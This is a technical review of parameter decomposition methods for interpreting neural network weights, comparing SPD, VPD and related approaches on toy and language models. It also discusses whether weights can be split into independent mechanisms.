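Raising every importance to 1 would remove all error, so SPD also penalizes $\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$ for some positive power $p$. With this penalty, a part should end up with a high importance only where removing it increases the error. Another loss is the squared difference between the sum of the parts and the weights. The last is a second reconstruction loss that masks one matrix at a time, because masking every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal.

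On the five-feature toy model, SPD's parts matched the true directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were within 1 percent of the true lengths. SPD also passed a test that APD failed. The researchers inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the toy model. Every input uses the whole matrix, so splitting it into one part per feature has no benefit. SPD used only two of its 20 available parts, and those two added up to the matrix.

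A third toy model computes 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with only 50 neurons. APD and SPD both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one per function, each spread over many neurons. For the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back, APD also found about 100 parts, and Braun and colleagues accepted this as correct. SPD instead found 50 parts that are nearly always important together, which amounts to a single rank-50 component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that SPD's answer is better and attributes APD's to a poor choice of $k$. SPD's parts fit the toy network more closely, but the accepted answer changed between the two papers, so the ground truth for this test is somewhat less certain than "known" suggests.

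SPD is also sensitive to the weight on the importance penalty. One feature activates many parts if the weight is too low, and the rank-50 component breaks into roughly one part per feature if it is too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced much of this breakage to an implementation detail that let masks fall slightly below zero. The breakage largely disappeared when they kept the masks from going negative.

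### Worst-case masks and a penalty on frequent use

When researchers moved to language models, they found problems that had not shown up in the toy models. With thousands of unimportant parts, random masks almost never produce a harmful combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition on random masks alone, they could find permitted removals that left the network worse than random guessing at reproducing its original output.

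Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore trains on two kinds of mask, both of which use the formula above. The numbers $r_c$ are random in one kind, while in the other an optimizer searches for values that do as much damage as possible. Longer searches than the ones used in training still find very harmful combinations.

Bushnaq and colleagues also noticed that some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation pointed along the part's read vector or against it. Restricting parts to rank one doesn't prevent this kind of sharing. Suppose two circuits write to the same direction $u$ but read from different directions $v_A$ and $v_B$. Their sum is

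$$u v_A^\top + u v_B^\top = u\,(v_A + v_B)^\top,$$

which also has rank one. If the circuits are never active together, the importance penalty gives no reason to separate them, because one part that is important at 100 token positions costs the same as two parts that are important at 50 each.

VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all $N$ token positions in a batch. The penalty is

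$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

For the merged part, $s_c = 100$ and the term inside the sum is $100 \times \log_2 101 \approx 666$. For the two separate parts it is $2 \times 50 \times \log_2 51 \approx 567$, so separating them gives a smaller total. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mostly by trial and error. They justify it by arguing that an error in a frequently used part does damage on more inputs, so that part has to be described with more digits. They aren't confident that the formula is the best measure of simplicity, and say that the field lacks a principled one.

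Another change concerns the sum. However well the parts fit, they rarely add up to exactly the original matrix. VPD collects the difference in a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta\, \Delta.$$

The first equation holds by definition, so the decomposition is always parameter-faithful in a strict sense. To stop the remainder from hiding part of the computation, VPD fixes the remainder's importance at zero. Its mask $m_\Delta$ can then take any value between 0 and 1, and a large loss term keeps the remainder's entries small. No choice of remainder can show whether a network's mechanisms combine by addition.

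The complete loss has five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalizes | Property it serves | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the network under worst-case masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the network under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ at each position | Few parts per input | 0.0002 |
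| Frequency minimality | The faster-growing penalty on frequent use | Simple parts | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | The average squared entry of $\Delta$ | Parameter faithfulness | 10,000,000 |

These weights determine the penalty for using a part. In a batch of 32,768 token positions, a part that is fully important at 1 percent of them has $s_c \approx 328$, so each use adds a penalty of about $0.0002 + 0.0001 \times 8.4 \approx 0.001$. Marking the part as important at a position is worthwhile only if it lowers the average of the two reconstruction losses by more than this penalty.

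The power $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At $p = 2$, the penalty on an importance of 0.01 is 0.0001 of the penalty on an importance of 1, so small values are barely penalized and training can proceed gently. At $p = 0.4$, that fraction rises to 0.16, and the penalty pushes small values to zero.

In SPD's toy experiments, a tiny network predicted each part's importance from a single number, the dot product of the activation with the part's read vector. VPD instead uses a large transformer, which takes the inputs to every weight matrix at every token position, including later ones. It needs this context because a part that writes information at one token may matter only if a later token attends to it. Judging by its dimensions, this predictor has around 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model Bushnaq and colleagues used it on. The masked weights, not the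 predictor, compute the model's output, but nobody has explained how the predictor predicts which parts are important.

### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their 67-million-weight model, leaving out the embeddings. They used 38,912 rank-one parts, which together contain about 121 million numbers, roughly four times as many as the original matrices. They trained the parts for 400,000 steps on ordinary text.

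By the end, 9,972 parts were in use, meaning that each had an average importance above one millionth. At a typical token position, 205 had an importance above zero.

| Layer | Parts available | Parts in use | Average per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

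That is an average of between eight and nine parts per matrix, compared with a possible rank of 768. The reduction is large, but the explanation is still long. A 20-token prompt would involve about 4,100 uses of a part, not counting the ways the parts affect one another.

Many of the parts are easy to describe. In the attention block of layer 1, one part of the key matrix is important on the word "it", and another on newlines and end-of-text markers. One part of the value matrix is important on "and", "or" and "but". Most query and key parts have substantial weights in all six heads, which fits the earlier finding that attention to recent tokens is spread across several heads.

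To see how well the parts reproduce the model's predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy on held-out text under several kinds of mask. They left the remainder out in every case:

| Masks | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
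| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" expresses a loss as the share of training the original network needed to reach it. The original network trained for 100,000 steps, and its loss first fell to 2.94 after 11.8 percent of them. With only the parts that have nonzero importance, the network therefore predicts text about as well as the original did around step 11,800. The percentages look much worse than the losses because most of the drop in loss happens early in training. The rise in cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 19 instead of 1 in 15.

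Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other published figure to compare with. Replacing the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with those of a 16-million-latent sparse autoencoder recovered 10 percent. The comparison is loose because it assumes that both networks used training compute about equally efficiently. A replacement can also predict text well without reproducing the network. Under the random masks used in training, which affect a random selection of the 24 matrices, the KL divergence from the network was about 0.24. That is nearly twice the 0.13 rise in cross-entropy in the table, so some predictions seem to have changed without getting worse.

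Random masks do less damage than removing all the unimportant parts completely, which is odd because neither should make a difference if the parts are unimportant. Random masks leave about half of each such part in place on average, and that half evidently helps. Some of the parts predicted to be unimportant must therefore together contribute something the network uses.

Bushnaq and colleagues could have improved the results in the lower rows of the table by training on those masks, but they chose not to because parts invented for particular inputs could score almost perfectly there, as the lookup table did. The 2.94 is therefore more informative than a circuit's score on the exact test used to select it. In the first row, where every part is kept, the loss of 2.72 confirms only that the remainder does very little, since any split of the weights with an equally small remainder would give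 the same loss.

As a more direct test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand a part in layer 2 that is important where the model completes text emoticons such as ":)". They added the direction for the letter "o" to the part's write vector, and the model then tended to complete the emoticons as ":o". This is good evidence that the part affects emoticons and little else, although the researchers acknowledge that they picked an unusually clean example. A conventional method, which trained a small low-rank addition to the same matrix on 947 examples, changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the hand edit.

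### Grouping parts into components

A mechanism may need several rank-one parts from different matrices, so the parts still have to be grouped into mechanisms. In toy models, researchers can do this by eye. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an algorithm that merges parts when doing so shortens the description of what the network uses.

Suppose there are $k$ groups. Let $s_i$ be the number of token positions where at least one part of group $i$ is important, and let $n_i$ be the number of parts in it. The cost of a grouping is

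$$\sum_i s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, n_i\big).$$

Each time a group is important, we need $\log_2 k$ bits to identify it, and we add $\alpha$ for every part we then have to inspect. Merging two parts into one group saves bits when both are important, because we identify one group instead of two, but we have to inspect both parts even when only one is important.

For example, let $k = 1{,}024$, so that a name costs 10 bits, and let $\alpha = 1$. Two parts are each important at 100 positions. Separately, they cost $200 \times 11 = 2{,}200$. If they coincide at 90 positions, the merged group is important at 110 and costs $110 \times 12 = 1{,}320$, so merging is worthwhile. If they coincide at only 5, the merged group is important at 195 positions and costs 2,340, so the parts should stay apart. (This ignores the tiny change in $k$.)

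The algorithm starts with each part in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks one of the few pairs whose merger gives the lowest value of the objective, with some randomness so that an early mistake doesn't determine every later merge. It continues until one group is left, and the researchers then go back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

This is probably the least developed step of the method. The groups depend on $\alpha$, which Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune carefully. The algorithm also counts parts as coinciding only if they are important at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism in which a query part at one token works with a key part at another. The researchers rarely used the groups, because they could interpret most single parts without them. Most of their results therefore concern rank-one pieces of mechanisms,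 and the full components have yet to be worked out.

### Splitting gradients instead of weights

Four other papers change some of the assumptions behind these methods. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split gradients. For each input, they pick a second input at random and compute how the difference between the network's two outputs would respond to a small change in every weight. They then learn a set of directions in weight space, a few of which should be enough to rebuild any one of these gradients:

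$$\nabla D \approx V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\text{in}}\,\nabla D.$$

The matrix $V_{\text{in}}$ measures how strongly the gradient $\nabla D$ involves each direction, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest of these measurements, and $V_{\text{out}}$ reconstructs a gradient from those. The directions can have a rank above one, so a single direction can represent a mechanism that needs several dimensions.

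On the five-feature toy model, the method recovered one direction per feature, each nearly parallel to the true direction. The rebuilt gradients were off by 19 percent, which Chrisman and colleagues attributed to interference. Shifting the weights along one direction mostly changed the output for the matching feature, and a large enough shift switched that feature off.

The learned directions don't have to add up to the weights, and each is interchangeable with its opposite. They show which weights matter together on an input, but not how much of each weight belongs to which mechanism. Gradients also describe only the effects of small weight changes. Chrisman and colleagues found computations harder to switch off in networks whose outputs respond to weight changes in more complicated ways.

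### An induction circuit and two sentences in GPT-2

Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), several months before VPD. They pointed out that SPD's importance predictors use only one token at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", such a predictor could give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, even though the second is likely to matter more for what follows. They added a small attention step so that the predictor could also use the other tokens.

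They first used SPD to decompose a two-layer network that finds an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeats the token that followed it. This task, called induction, requires two steps. At the token after the first special token, the network has to record which token came before. At the final token, it then has to attend to that record and copy the identity of the token there. SPD needed one part for each query and key matrix and one for the first value matrix. It needed 11 for the second value matrix, with about five active at a time, presumably because that matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

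This is the expected circuit, and the reduced network reproduced the output almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of 0.0001. But its first-layer attention pattern matched less well, with a divergence of 0.385 from the original. I would want to know why before calling the decomposition mechanistically faithful.

For GPT-2 Small, Christensen and Smith used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the network goes unused, and training can build a new, smaller circuit there. To discourage this, they replaced only random subsets of the matrices, so that the rank-one parts had to work alongside the original weights.

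The decomposition had 96 active parts. In the first MLP, one part was active only on "obe", one only on "Bryant" and one only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original network made that athlete's sport a much less likely answer and had little effect on answers about the other athlete. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

These edits show that the directions matter in GPT-2 itself, which the decomposition alone could not show. But we can't learn from two sentences what else the parts do, or whether the same split would suit other text.

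### Sparse read and write vectors

VPD's parts are sparse in the sense that few of them are important on any one input. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make the vectors inside each part sparse. They approximate a matrix as a product,

$$W \approx AB,$$

where most entries of $A$ and $B$ are zero. In their convention, activations multiply the matrix from the left, so each column of $A$, paired with the matching row of $B$, forms a rank-one part that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. There is no importance predictor, and all the parts stay on for every input until someone selects a circuit.

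An algorithm from model compression alternates between fitting $A$ and fitting $B$, using a small sample of the activations that normally reach the matrix. The researchers also tried fitting the weights alone. With a quarter as many nonzero numbers as the original matrix, this version had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations, but it was worse at predicting text. A smaller overall error in the weights doesn't help if the remaining errors fall in directions the network uses often.

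Yan and colleagues replaced single MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion weights. The replacements matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1 percent as much data. On tasks such as identifying the right name in a sentence, their circuits also preserved the behaviour with far fewer connections, and removing far fewer was enough to destroy it.

Some of that advantage comes from how they count connections. A connection is a nonzero entry in a part's read or write vector, so one ordinary dense part of a GPT-2 MLP matrix counts as 3,840 connections, and a sparse part is bound to score better. But they also report needing fewer parts. It is also unclear why a mechanism should write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, since the stream has no special directions.

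They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once. The small errors accumulated, raising the cross-entropy to 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries on text lowered it to 3.44. This was slightly better than the 3.45 of a model with the same number of nonzero weights trained from scratch using Gao and colleagues' approach. The decomposition and fine-tuning took about 21 million tokens, while training from scratch took 2.9 billion.

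That comparison leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain a model that already exists. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for that aim, because it trains the factors to predict text rather than to imitate GPT-2. The result is a sparse model related to GPT-2, and GPT-2 itself may not use the circuits found in it.

### Larger models

Yan and colleagues also tried VPD on single matrices of pretrained models. VPD didn't become accurate enough with its original objective to compare circuits fairly, so they used a variant trained to reproduce the matrix's own output. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai had similar trouble in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) and responded with a different method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition.

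They train the rank-one parts together with a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream, with one learned feature per part. Feature $c$ acts as a switch for part $c$. If $z_c$ is the feature's activation and $x$ is the input to the matrix, the decomposition's output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c\,:\,z_c > 0} (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c.$$

Training makes $\hat{y}$ match the matrix's output $Wx$, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass back through later layers. Cao and colleagues applied this method to one matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, allowing an average of 32 active parts per token.

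To judge whether the parts were interpretable, they showed a language model four passages where a part was active and one where a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma, it was right 62 percent of the time for the new method and 20 percent for VPD, which is no better than chance. VPD's parts on Gemma also tended to be active on the same tokens as each other. Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD's parts about as coherent as transcoder latents on a similar test in their own 67-million-weight model, once they ignored importances below 0.1. The failure on Gemma could come from the model's size, from decomposing only one matrix or from poor settings. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD's learning rates and importance penalty usually need extensive tuning for each new model.

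Cao and colleagues scaled up their method partly by dropping two of VPD's conditions. Their parts don't have to add up to the weights, and the output doesn't have to stay about the same when the inactive parts are partially removed. They tried adding both conditions and found mixed or negative effects. Without these conditions, little prevents the method from learning parts tailored to particular kinds of input, as a transcoder can, and they show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. High interpretability scores are good evidence that the switches follow recognizable features, but much weaker evidence that the matrix is really made of these parts. The 67-million-weight model still appears to be the largest in which anyone has tried to meet all of VPD's conditions in every attention and MLP matrix.

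## Whether a network's weights can be split this way

Parameter decomposition rests on an assumption called weight linearity, which says that a network's weights are a sum of parts, each able to carry out its own mechanism. For a network with three mechanisms A, B and C, it means that

$$\theta_{ABC} = \theta_{AB} + \theta_C = \theta_A + \theta_B + \theta_C,$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ stands for weights that run A and B but not C. Finding parts with the right sum is easy, because a remainder can absorb any difference. The stronger claim is that $\theta_A$ still runs mechanism A when the other parts are gone. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the paper that introduced APD, described this in 2025 as a crucial and unusual assumption, and was unsure whether real networks satisfy it.

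### Three features in a plane

Heimersheim's main example is a matrix that multiplies every vector by 5, in a network that stores three features in two dimensions. The feature directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_2 = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_3 = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.866\end{pmatrix}.$$

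The natural split has one part per feature, $5\,v_i v_i^\top$, which reads feature $i$ and writes it back five times as strong. But these parts add up to too much:

$$5\,v_1v_1^\top + 5\,v_2v_2^\top + 5\,v_3v_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix}7.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The excess comes from overlap. When only feature 1 is active, its own part outputs the correct $5v_1$. The other two parts each read −0.5 and together add $2.5v_1$.

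Reducing the strength of each part from 5 to 10/3 fixes the sum. But then the first part alone outputs only $3.33v_1$, two thirds of the right answer, and the parts for features 2 and 3 have to supply the rest. All three parts are therefore important even when only one feature is active.

No other choice of three parts would do better, because a matrix's effect on two of these directions determines its effect on the whole plane. A part that outputs zero for features 2 and 3 therefore also outputs zero for feature 1. The split can work only if a later step removes the errors, as the ReLU does in the pentagon example.

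A transcoder can have one latent per feature here because it adds ReLUs that the matrix lacks. When only feature 1 is active, the other two latents have pre-activations of −0.5 and output zero, so the transcoder outputs exactly $5v_1$. But when features 1 and 2 are both active, their latents each have a pre-activation of only 0.5, and the transcoder outputs half of what the matrix does.

Heimersheim concludes that $M$ is a single component, which is also how APD would describe it. Bushnaq supports this on grounds of description length, since a plane can hold a huge number of feature directions and listing a part for each would take far more numbers than the four in the matrix. This seems right, because $M$ does the same thing to every vector and the list of features adds no information about it. The example is therefore consistent with weight linearity, but it rules out the idea that every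 feature passing through a matrix should have its own part.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) show in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that the answer can change when one only wants to explain some of the inputs. Their method finds rank-one parts for a chosen set of inputs and leaves everything else in a catch-all matrix, which stays on for other inputs. They applied it to the identity matrix in the five-feature toy model, which SPD had split into two parts. Targeting a single feature gave one part, which maps that feature's direction to itself, while targeting three features recovered the whole rank-two matrix.

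### Parts that share a neuron

The main argument against weight linearity concerns neurons that receive input from several parts. Suppose a neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

where one part supplies $a$ and another supplies $b$. If $b = 1$, the neuron outputs $a$ whenever $a$ is positive. If we remove the second part, the neuron outputs nothing until $a$ exceeds 1, so an input of 0.8 that used to pass through now disappears. What the first part accomplishes depends on whether the second is there. Heimersheim argues that weights would need to be quite special for parts to work independently under these conditions.

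The problem is mild if the two parts are never in use together, because $b$ is then already zero whenever $a$ matters, and removing the second part changes nothing. If they are always in use together, it makes sense to treat them as one mechanism. The hard case is two separate mechanisms that often run at the same time and share neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training discourages this case, because unrelated circuits that disturb each other would produce wrong answers. They roughly tested this in their 67-million-weight model by scoring pairs of parts that feed the same MLP. The score is the product of two ratios. The first measures how much the parts write to the same neurons, and the second measures how much they are important and strongly active at the same tokens. A part scores 1 with itself.

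In layer 0, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were between parts that the clustering algorithm had grouped into the same component, or involved a few parts that interact with nearly everything. Layer 1 had many more strong interactions, which may mean that its decomposition is somewhat pathological. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude, and it doesn't capture how much an interaction affects the output. They also suspect that the scores are low because parts that interact a lot are hard to remove separately. If so, the low scores partly result from how the method selects parts.

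### Circuits that add up by construction

The best argument for weight linearity is that one can build networks that have it, even when circuits share neurons. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) compress $T$ small networks, each with $d$ neurons per layer, into one large network with $D$ neurons per layer. They assume that $D$ is less than $Td$, so some of the small networks must share neurons.

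The construction copies each small neuron onto several large ones, arranged so that any two circuits share at most one large neuron. Let $w_t$ be the weight matrix of circuit $t$ at some layer. A matrix $U_t$ recovers the circuit's activations from the previous layer by averaging the copies, and $E_t$ spreads the result over the circuit's neurons in the next layer. The large network's weight matrix is then

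$$W = \sum_t E_t\, w_t\, U_t.$$

Each term is a complete copy of one circuit's weights and computes exactly what that circuit does when run alone. With all the terms present, the circuits interfere through the neurons they share. If $z$ circuits are active at once, the typical error is small only if

$$\sqrt{zT}\,\frac{d}{D}$$

is small. Ignoring constants and the number of active circuits, this allows up to about $D^2/d^2$ circuits, or roughly one small weight for each weight in the large network. The number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width, so computing with overlapping features is far more expensive than storing them.

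The construction also requires that inactive circuits not respond to small amounts of noise. A circuit's weights stay in the network when the circuit is off, so noise from all $T$ circuits would otherwise pass to the next layer. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024), the first version of the work, was wrong about how errors grow over several layers. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, address the same problem with error-correcting layers, which let a network of width $d$ run much deeper computations of width about $d^{1.5}$.

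In *Rotations in Superposition*, Linsefors and Bushnaq tested their construction on a network whose weights they set by hand. Each layer had 1,000 neurons and held 557 four-neuron circuits, where only 250 would have fit without sharing neurons. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector if its switch was on and was supposed to output zero otherwise. The average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first three of five rotations. After that, the errors became large enough to turn on neurons in inactive circuits, which let in more noise.

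Their error formulas were accurate when $T(d/D)^2$ was below about 0.004. At this width, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. The limit grows with the square of the width, so if the same threshold held for 10,000 neurons, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing.

Such constructions prove that weight linearity and shared neurons are compatible, but training may not produce networks like them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the known constructions generally need most weights to be zero or negligible, while the circuits it reports in a toy model are dense. Heimersheim likewise knew of no trained model that computes the way these constructions do.

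Large models may not need to share neurons so heavily. Bushnaq reports that, in early attempts to decompose GPT-2 Small, layers seem to rarely have more rank-one pieces than neurons, let alone the square of the number of neurons. This could be because many memorized facts share machinery. A model that stores both the city of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France can use some of the same neurons to produce "Paris" in each case. There would then be fewer independent circuits to separate, but they could still be spread over shared neurons.

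### Known answers that are too easy

The toy models with known answers provide less evidence than their near-perfect scores suggest. Heimersheim names two in which weight linearity clearly holds: the toy model of superposition and a small hand-coded network that computes piecewise-linear functions. In both, each entry of a weight matrix belongs to exactly one mechanism, so sorting the entries by mechanism automatically gives parts that add up to the full matrix. In the five-feature model, for example, column 3 of the first matrix is used only for feature 3.

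Heimersheim finds these cases unsatisfactory because neurons in realistic networks are probably part of several mechanisms. A decomposition would then have to divide individual weights between mechanisms, and each piece might not work on its own.

The toy model with 100 functions and 50 neurons probably isn't a real example of computation in superposition, according to its creators. They first thought it was, and it looked like a harder test because it has more functions than neurons. In the forum discussion of SPD, Bushnaq agreed that the later conclusion makes the model a worse testbed than they had hoped. Recovering 100 parts from its input matrix is still a success for the method, but it is weak evidence about networks whose circuits do overlap.

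### The objection to requiring a sum

One reader in that discussion argued that requiring the parts to add up to the weights defeats the method. In superposition, the reader reasoned, several computations use the same weights, so the parts should add up to more than the network, as they do in the three-feature example. A method that forces the sum to match could then split a matrix only when the features don't really overlap, and would otherwise have to return the whole matrix. The reader cited the 100-function model, where SPD split the input matrix but left the output matrix as one rank-50 block.

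Bushnaq replied that this overlooks the nonlinearities. SPD returns a matrix whole if the network uses it as one linear map, but usually splits it if a ReLU follows. Superposition allows more features than dimensions, but not more circuits than weights. In the known constructions, the circuits' weights add up to the network's.

The reader pointed out that an MLP's output matrix writes straight to the residual stream, which has a linear path to the output scores, so SPD might never be able to split the matrix. The reader took the failure to split it as a sign that something had gone wrong, but Bushnaq expected that leaving it whole would often be correct. In a network that computes in superposition, the input matrix should be a sum over circuits, but reading out each circuit's result separately would add a lot of noise, so the output matrix may work best as one global map.

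Vigouroux and Sharkey have some evidence that output matrices in language models can be split. They decomposed a 12-layer model on two lines of Python, `import numpy as` and `import pandas as`, which it completes with "np" and "pd". They then swapped the write vectors of two parts in an MLP output matrix and of two parts in an attention value matrix, adjusting the vectors' lengths. The edited model completed each line with the other line's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text barely changed. They tried only these two pairs, but it would be hard to get this result if the output matrix had no separable parts.

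Parts that don't add up to the weights can also be useful. When Cao and colleagues subtracted selected parts from an attention output matrix in Qwen3 8B, the effect on a single chosen feature was 6.7 times as concentrated as when they subtracted random parts. With VPD's parts, it was only 0.9 times as concentrated. But parts that allow targeted edits aren't necessarily independent. In the three-feature example, subtracting $5\,v_1v_1^\top$ from $M$ removes feature 1's output completely, but it also lowers the reading along $v_2$ from 5 to 3.75 when only feature 2 is active.

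Whether the parts add up also depends on which matrices one splits, a point the blogger guydar makes in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*. An attention head's value and output matrices act together as a single product. If each is a sum of two parts, the product has four terms:

$$(O_1 + O_2)(V_1 + V_2) = O_1V_1 + O_2V_2 + O_1V_2 + O_2V_1.$$

If the mechanisms are $O_1V_1$ and $O_2V_2$, they add up to the head's full effect only if the cross terms $O_1V_2$ and $O_2V_1$ sum to zero. Assuming that the two matrices can be split separately is therefore different from assuming that their product can be split.

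### Several mechanisms in one rank-one part

Even if the weights do split into mechanisms, rank is an unreliable guide to the boundaries between them. The clearest example is the network design in *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025). The network runs only one circuit at a time, passing its data back and forth between two blocks of neurons. The input specifies the two blocks, and a large negative bias keeps all the others inactive. Each pair of blocks can have its own circuit, so a few blocks are enough for many circuits.

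In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, 64 circuits fit into layers 21 neurons wide. Each circuit needs a rank-one matrix, but the circuits come in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, so the eight matrices in a group add up to a single rank-one matrix, as in the earlier example of two merged circuits. A decomposition could describe all 64 circuits with eight parts, each important whenever any of its eight circuits runs. Although each part would have rank one, the simplest possible, and only one would be important at a time, each would contain eight unrelated mechanisms.

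VPD's frequency penalty is lower when the circuits are separated, and the reduction grows with the size of the group. If each of the eight circuits runs at 100 token positions, separating them would lower the total penalty on these uses by about a quarter, given the penalty weights Bushnaq and colleagues used for their language model.

The penalty rewards any split into less frequently used parts that keeps the output accurate when the unimportant ones are removed, whether or not the parts are really different mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism closes both round and square brackets, and the two kinds of bracket produce perpendicular activations. Its read vector could then be the sum of two vectors, one for each kind, and splitting the mechanism into two parts would lower the penalty. Whether two parts describe the network better than one depends on what counts as a mechanism.

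The penalty also doesn't separate mechanisms that always run together. If two parts of the same matrix always read 2 and 3 on the chosen inputs, their joint output is always $2u_A + 3u_B$, which a single part can produce. Vigouroux and Sharkey think this happened when they decomposed the four-layer model on the two lines of Python. They found 77 parts in use, whereas the same inputs activate 1,708 parts in the full decomposition. More varied inputs can separate such mechanisms, so the parts found depend partly on the data.

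### Mechanisms that need more than one dimension

Some mechanisms can't fit into a rank-one part. A quarter turn in a plane, for example, has the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = (Ra)\,a^\top + (Rb)\,b^\top,$$

where $a$ and $b$ can be any two perpendicular vectors of length one. Every choice gives two rank-one parts that add up to $R$, and no choice describes the rotation better than another. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore consider the individual parts of such a mechanism meaningless and expect them to vary between runs. Only their sum describes what the network does.

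Grouping the parts after training can recover the sum, but training has already treated them as independent. Suppose two parts of one mechanism write 3 and −3 to the same neuron on an input where the mechanism has no effect. Removing only one part shifts the neuron by 3, so VPD would have to mark both as important, even though removing the whole mechanism would change nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their condition stricter than necessary, and suggest grouping parts during training. They don't know how much difference it makes in practice.

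Rank also says little about how complicated a computation is. The 768-by-768 identity matrix has rank 768 but leaves its input unchanged. A rank-one matrix feeding an MLP passes along only one number, $t = v \cdot x$, but the neurons can turn that number into something elaborate. Three ReLUs are enough to make a triangular bump:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(t-2).$$

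This curve is zero up to $t = 0$, rises to 1 at $t = 1$, and falls back to zero at $t = 2$. Thousands of neurons with different biases could give the curve thousands of bends, even though the part that feeds them still has rank one.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that rank and frequency of use are only proxies for simplicity. Their method searches for a short description of the weights used on an input, but understanding the network requires a short description of the computation those weights perform, including at the nonlinearities.

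## When a part counts as used on an input

To describe the weights a network uses on an input, we need a rule for which ones count as used. Existing methods follow four rules. Under the first three, a unit counts as used if it was active, if it had a large attribution (an estimate of how much its activity contributed to the output), or if it belongs to the circuit for the task. Under the fourth, a rank-one part counts as used if removing it would change the output.

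| What counts as used | Scope | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| An active unit | One input | Results of the computation |
| A unit with a large attribution | One input | How some results affected others |
| A unit in the task's circuit | Usually a set of inputs | The machinery that did the computing |
| A rank-one part that had to stay | One position in one input | The machinery that did the computing |

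An attribution multiplies the activation of a neuron or latent, which is a number the network has computed, by a sensitivity. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies Gemma 3 4B, still builds its graphs from attributions as Ameisen and colleagues defined them. Such a graph can show that a "Texas" latent influenced the answer without showing which of the model's own weights produced it.

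A circuit usually covers many inputs. Gao and colleagues, for example, apply one mask to every prompt in a task, so a node can belong to the circuit and still do nothing on a particular prompt. Causal importance instead has a separate value for each rank-one part at each token position.

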